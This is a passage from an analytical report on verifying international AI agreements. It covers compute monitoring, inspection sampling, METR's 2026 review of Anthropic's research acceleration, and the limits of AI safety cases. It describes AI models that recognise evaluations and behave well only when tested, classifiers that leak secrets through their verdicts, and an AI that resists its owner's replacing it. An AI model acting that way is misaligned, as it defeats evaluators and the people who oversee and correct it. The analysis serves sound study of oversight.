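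These results still need testing at a real data centre. Some harmless programs have a similar rhythm and would set off the alarm. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and an operator might install one anyway to protect the electricity grid.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a language model has to write many answers before the developer can train it on their scores, and writing answers is inference. Suppose the developer trains on only a quarter of what the model writes. By the rules of thumb used earlier, writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, but chips do useful work only 10% of the time when writing, compared with 40% when training. For every token used in training, the model writes four, which takes 4 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = 80 units of chip time, while training takes 6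 ÷ 0.4 = 15. The chips therefore spend about 84% of their time on inference.

The developer could also divide the work between two sites. If the declared site only generates answers and another site trains a new model on them, a power meter at the declared site will correctly show only inference, even though the site is helping to build the new model.

Network records would reveal more, because the declared site needs the updated model after each round of training. A site that only serves customers has little reason to receive a new terabyte-sized model every hour. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a "Glass Perimeter", in which all data enters and leaves the building as light and a splitter gives both sides a copy. The idea is at an early stage. The copy would also show a rival government what customers ask. If the company encrypted the traffic to prevent this, the copy would reveal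 little beyond how much data moved and when.

### Checking the records

Inspectors could check the site's work without reading all of it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. The site logs each job and gives inspectors a hash of the log, the kind of short fingerprint that Anthropic published for its list of software flaws.
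2. Inspectors later choose some jobs at random.
3. The company sends the full records of those jobs to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the records match the hash, run the jobs again and compare the results.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The company can't rewrite a log afterwards, because the new version would not match the hash. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, and a cheat could try to keep its own discrepancies within that margin. Baker and colleagues also want better ways to detect data and code designed to pass such a check.

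Re-running a job shows that the logged work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors could compare the electricity the logged jobs should have used with what the site actually used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden computing this comparison could miss. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing larger than the machine's declared capacity, partly because the energy needed for each operation varies so much. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included re-running the declared work, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9% of capacity.

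Even 5.9% of a large site's computing power is a lot. If each of the 100,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden work could run at 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOPs, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about two days, but would need more than six months to reach 10²⁶. The same inspection might therefore be good enough to enforce a limit on frontier training but nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's limit.

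Chips could also keep their own records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a meter in a protected part of the chip that measures activity and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the figure came from that chip and nobody has altered it. Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margin of error.

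But a signature doesn't prove that the meter's readings are accurate, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They estimate that new on-chip features would take several years to spread, while devices outside the chips might be ready after several months of focused work. In July 2025, they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Most progress since then has been in small experiments, and Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes technical demonstrations as still in their infancy.

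### Sixty random checks and one hidden site

Inspectors can catch a large diversion by re-running a small random sample of jobs. A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so the site's 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. Suppose the owner diverts 5% of them, or 150,000, to secret training. Each random check then has a 95% chance of picking an honest chip-day. The chance that 60 checks all pick honest ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one diverted chip-day. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chip-days diverted and hardly at all on the size of the site.

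Small diversions are harder to find. At the training speed assumed earlier for an H100, 150,000 chip-days amount to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. An owner who wanted 10²⁴ FLOPs would need to divert just under 1% of the month's chip time, and 60 checks would catch that only 44% of the time. Inspectors would need about 310 checks to catch it 95% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that every check on a diverted chip-day exposes the diversion. If only half of those checks do, 60 checks catch the 5% diversion 78% of the time. The inspectors must also choose which jobs to check after the owner has handed over the hashes, or the owner will be honest about those particular jobs.

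These checks can't detect chips at an undeclared site. Suppose the owner diverts nothing at the declared site and instead puts 5,000 extra chips in an unlisted warehouse. Those chips provide the same 150,000 chip-days a month, but the chance of catching the owner at the declared site is 1 − 1⁶⁰ = 0, and it would still be zero with 6,000 checks.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, outlines monitoring equipment that governments could add to existing data centres. A reader of an online version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that the system would fail if a government and its companies could build sites that inspectors didn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it outside the design because he saw it as more a political problem than a technical one.

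Harack and colleagues explain that this is hard because a state can easily show inspectors a site that exists but can't show them that it has no others. The best it can do is account for as many chips as possible, which leaves fewer for secret work. Even a good count leaves room for cheating. If outsiders know a country has 10 million chips, give or take 5%, it could be hiding 500,000, five times as many as our declared site contains.

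Spies and whistleblowers are more useful against hidden sites than any sensor at a declared one. A warehouse with 5,000 chips might use about 7 megawatts and is hard to tell from a factory by satellite, but people have to buy the chips, install them and write the code. If 100 people know the secret and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, there is an 87% chance that it gets out. That falls to 18% if only ten people know, and fewer people will need to know as AI agents take over more of the work.

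### An inspector that gives only a verdict

Inspectors would have to read what a model writes to rule out that it is designing its successor. Humans who did this would learn trade secrets that they couldn't forget. The MAIM proposal therefore suggests AI inspectors, which would examine code and commands on site and might report only whether the site complies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which one country builds a classifier and the other runs it on everything its models read and write. The country that built the classifier receives only the verdict, "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could examine the rejected cases on computers with no outside connection.

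Short verdicts can still leak secrets if there are enough of them. If the site handles 100 million conversations a day, a classifier with hidden instructions could encode up to 12.5 megabytes a day in its yes-or-no verdicts. A single daily verdict for the whole site would carry only one bit. Errors are also a problem, because a classifier that wrongly rejected 0.1% of harmless conversations would send the committee about 100,000 a day.

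Both countries would have reason to distrust the inspector. Its builder might have hidden a spying function in it. The host might feed it invented conversations, or experiment in private to find out which wording gets past it. Harack and colleagues hope that rivals could solve this problem by reviewing each other's code in the neutral data centre and keeping some of their tests secret. This should work fairly well for ordinary software but less well for a large AI model, because reading the model's code doesn't reveal how it will behave.

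### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

States also worry about what inspectors will learn by accident. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, no deal is possible.

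Suppose a rival wants an 80% chance of catching a diversion. Chip counts and an outside meter give it a 50% chance, and re-running a sample of the site's computations gives it 90%. The two states can make a deal if the owner accepts the re-runs, but not if the rival would also learn from them how to cripple the site.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. This is a good reason to invest in monitoring methods that protect secrets. But the model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating and never raises a false alarm. Data-centre monitors do raise false alarms, so agreements on AI are probably harder to reach than in the model.

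Iraq shows how inspections can fail to reassure a rival. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because, Coe and Vaynman argue, it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the invasion of 2003. American analysts were also unwilling to treat a lack of evidence as reassuring, because outsiders had missed most of Iraq's earlier biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

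Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that with AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A state that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival can use better AI to learn more from the remaining data, but it can use the same AI to infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's shortage of chips. The first state then restricts its data further, while politicians who dislike the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

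Daley compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers reflected how much doubt and spying a government would accept, rather than a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

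Power measurements could start the same cycle. A more sensitive probe is better at catching disguised training, but it might also reveal a model's design, which researchers have worked out from chips' physical signals. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what information leaves the building. He expects this to slow the cycle but not stop it.

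A little evidence suggests that filtering could work. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their accuracy barely fell when they cut the measurement rate 256-fold, so inspectors may be able to discard most of the detail and still recognize training. But Gargiulo and Kulp did not test how much inspectors could still learn about the model from the coarser signal.

### The inspection file as a target list

When states deter each other by threatening sabotage, the information needed to certify a site also helps a rival attack it. Satellites can already find a large data centre, but inspectors would learn which hall holds the newest chips, which pumps cool them, and which power lines and software they depend on. That knowledge would stay useful for years, whereas a certificate could be out of date within days because the owner can switch the chips to training. Iran had a similar reason to withhold the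 location of its uranium.

Monitoring equipment creates another risk, because a rival helps to design it and it sits close to the chips. If a device can switch chips off when it detects cheating, someone might use it to switch off an innocent site. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

Harack and colleagues suggest looking into military data centres housed in shipping containers, which inspectors would check and seal before the owner moved them to secret locations. Devices inside would keep reporting on the chips without revealing where they were. This would take the containers off the target list, but a spy who found one could easily mistake it for an undeclared site.

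A commercial site can't hide this way, because it needs large power lines and constant connections to its customers. Its owner could still keep the detailed records in the neutral data centre and give the rival only the verdicts. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors come across fewer secrets. Following this advice would mean moving military software out of the commercial data centres that already run it before inspectors arrive.

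## Would proof of safety protect a frontier project? The outside review of Anthropic in 2026

Besides letting inspectors check what the chips in its data centres are doing, a frontier laboratory could try to reassure rivals by proving that its AI will stay under human control. Whether that would protect it from sabotage depends on what the rivals fear. Proof of safety would address the fear that a superintelligence will escape its builders' control, but not the fear that the builders will use it to dominate everyone else. It may even increase the fear of domination, as safety research can, by making the builders more willing to go ahead.

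In this table, "safe" means that the owners can control the AI, and "shared" means that rival states build and hold it together.

| Project | Fear of lost control | Fear of domination |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, national | High for every state | Moderate, since the owner may hesitate to use it |
| Safe, national | Low | High for every rival |
| Unsafe, shared | High for every state | Low for members, moderate for states left out |
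| Safe, shared | Low | Low for members while the sharing lasts, high for states left out |

If a laboratory proved its national project safe, the project would move from the first row to the second. Every rival would have less reason to fear an accident, but it would also have to worry more about the project's owner.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The closest real case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

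METR saw a great deal, including training data on several stages of development, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to its list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got to. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

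Most of the review team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Part of their evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 with other developers' models included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

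METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. So Anthropic had apparently not begun an intelligence recursion, which requires fully autonomous research, but it was moving towards one.

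### The company's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed more uncertainty, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

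METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it stated in an amended filing that it had met that threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

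This is discouraging for anyone who wants to set a red line at some rate of AI progress. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, yet it could decide whether a project has crossed the line. Anthropic had all the data and still changed its judgment from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, partly because of a forecast. A rival with much less data could easily date the crossing half a year too early or too late.

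### What a foreign government could have learned

A foreign government that read METR's assessment would have learned roughly how fast Anthropic was improving its models and that AI was probably the main reason. It would have learned little about why METR believed this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid releasing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

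A rival would most want to understand those bottlenecks, since they affect whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious ones, but the public can't see the analysis. Anthropic's reason for the redactions also applies most strongly to the readers who most need reassurance. A Chinese official who saw the full evidence might worry less about a sudden leap, but Chinese laboratories might also learn how to go faster. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between monitoring and secrecy.

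Even the public version supports some alarming conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public text, asked how much AI must be helping each researcher if overall progress has doubled. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
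2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Tripling it without extra chips therefore takes nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the help they need keeps growing.

Cotra's own range for the second step is four to nine, and she guesses the figure is now about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about twelve, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

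Her calculation depends on a very simple model, which she calls "naive". But an analyst in Beijing could make the same calculation from the same web page and pass the result to the people who decide whether to order sabotage. The analyst would also find that METR judged the risk from the July models to be low, but that judgement concerned harm from the models themselves. METR didn't assess what Washington might do with a large lead, which it hadn't been asked to consider.

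The judgement was also old when METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. In that time, a company progressing at twice its previous pace makes as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months.

A foreign government would also have to trust the reviewers. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that companies could later deny it access if it criticized redactions. These disclosures help, but METR is still an American organization that needs an American company's permission.

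Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to widen access by letting evaluators from several organizations see roughly what the company's own risk teams see. Anthropic also wants to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The computing figure would interest a rival, but Bot Mutiny notes that partway through the review, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of the split between capability and safety work. If the new evaluators are all American, Beijing may discount their findings anyway.

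### What a safety case can establish

In fields such as nuclear power and railways, engineers write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. The developer has to show why the system is safe, and a reviewer looks for holes in the argument. For an AI model, the developer could argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that people would catch it if it tried, or that it would not try.

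Inability is the easiest of these to test. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) disagreed with the argument, which relied partly on a staff survey that had too few participants and counted one missing answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

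That evidence existed because Anthropic had released the model and many outsiders had tried it. Rivals would worry more about a model that only its owner had used, and a lack of public reports about such a model would mean very little. A laboratory trying to build a superintelligence also can't keep arguing that its models are too weak to be dangerous.

It would then have to argue that people would catch a misbehaving model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. Developers often have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning and block anything suspicious. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in frontier models. *Evidence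 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that warning, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A monitoring argument that was sound for one model may therefore fail for its successor.

The remaining argument, that a model would not try to cause harm, relies on tests of its behaviour, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) studied 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looks fake.

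Suppose, for example, that a model would do something dangerous in 1% of the situations it treats as real. If it treated every test as real, 300 tests would expose it about 95% of the time. But if it recognized nine in ten as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 30 could expose it, and it would pass all of them about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). Evaluators would then see the same 300 good results that a harmless model would produce.

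Reviewers also usually assume that the developer is honest. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined an earlier argument that Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, and cautioned that its methods would not stand up to a developer who tried to game them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Such reviews can improve a cooperative company's reasoning, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival superpower needs methods that work even when the developer is trying to cheat.

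Current tests can give fairly good evidence that a particular model lacks a particular ability, but much weaker evidence that a very capable model will stay under control. Even a perfect safety case would not show what the model's owner will tell it to do.

### Writing limits into the model

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, often called model specs, and train the models to follow them. Delaney suggests that the United States could use these rules to reassure China. A spec could forbid the AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to create a new AI without the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much.

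The AI would have to block new AIs, because otherwise its owner could retrain it or build another. But an AI that stops its owner from replacing it has escaped the owner's control in one important respect, which is what safety researchers are trying to prevent. If the AI misunderstood the rule, nobody could correct it. China would get a firmer promise against domination only by accepting a higher risk that people lose control of the AI.

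A ban on overthrowing governments would also leave much of the fear of domination in place. By Delaney's definition, China would be almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party lost power or if the country merely stopped being a great power. A model could obey the ban while helping the United States win every trade dispute and make China's nuclear weapons useless. China would still have to confirm that the model in use was the one with the published rules and that it followed them, and the limits of testing apply here too.

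A promise by Anthropic alone would be worth even less. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company shut off access for everyone. A government with that much power over a company could presumably demand a version with different rules.

### Why a promise may not outlast dominance

States keep many promises because they would lose more than they gained by breaking them. Suppose a government cares only about gains and losses, and breaking a promise would gain it 10 but lose it 30 through sanctions and retaliation. It will keep the promise. If a superintelligence protects it from nearly all retaliation and cuts the loss to 2, it will break the promise, and its rivals can work this out in advance. Delaney similarly finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. Even sincere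 leaders can't promise for their successors, as Iran found when the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement.

The winner might still show restraint. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that also allows victory with almost no losses. With only the first, the United States might decide that subduing China was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources or the risk that a few surviving warheads would reach American cities. But he also notes that stopping China from catching up later would be a reason to strike anyway. If China relied on American restraint, its independence would depend on a calculation it couldn't influence.

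Commitments are therefore more believable if they leave the rival with something it can use after the promise is broken.

| Commitment | What the rival still has if the owner breaks it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the model's rules | A published text | The owner can change the rules, or nobody can |
| Shared custody | Part of a key or an off-switch | The host may seize the model |
| Benefit sharing | Whatever it has already received | Future payments can stop |
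| Parity of access | Its own copy of the model | More owners who could lose control |

Shared custody would require a joint project, with the usual problems over voting, hosting and outsiders. Benefit sharing is easier to arrange but addresses a less serious fear. A promised share of the profits depends on the owner's goodwill, while medicines or power stations already delivered to the rival are harder to take back. Neither kind of benefit would do much to reassure a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

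Equal access to the model would address the fear of domination most directly. Delaney argues that danger comes from the gap between two countries' abilities, so China would probably be safe if its AI were always nearly as good as America's. But a copy of the model may not close the gap. If the United States had five times as many chips as China, it could run five times as many agents on the same model.

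Parity also gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake. If each of two owners has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its copy, the chance that at least one does is 19%. So parity would make most sense for models that already had a convincing safety case, which is one way proof of safety could help with both fears.

### How proof of safety could still prevent an attack

A rival might attack because it fears lost control or because it fears domination, so removing one fear should help. Suppose the first fear has a 20% chance of leading to an attack and the second independently has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one of them does is 44%. A convincing safety case that removed only the first fear would lower this to 30%. The safety case would also make an attack harder to justify to other countries, which might have sympathized with a state trying to prevent a catastrophe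 for everyone.

But the proof may well make the rival more likely to attack out of fear of domination, by convincing it that the owner will now go ahead. If the chance of such an attack rises from 30% to 45%, the laboratory is no safer than before.

The best argument that proof of safety would protect a project is that obtaining it would take time. If a laboratory had to pause before each new generation of models until outsiders accepted its safety case, rivals could use the delay to catch up. Delaney lists confidence in catching up among the reasons China might not attack. If the delay cut the danger from fear of domination to 20%, the total chance of an attack would be less than half of the original 44%. Reviewers would also be present at each pause and could warn of a sudden acceleration before it had gone far.

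This works only if the laboratory has to wait. Anthropic didn't wait for METR to finish. According to Mowshowitz, it published the safety documentation for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his article of 9 November, while METR's staff were still working inside the company.
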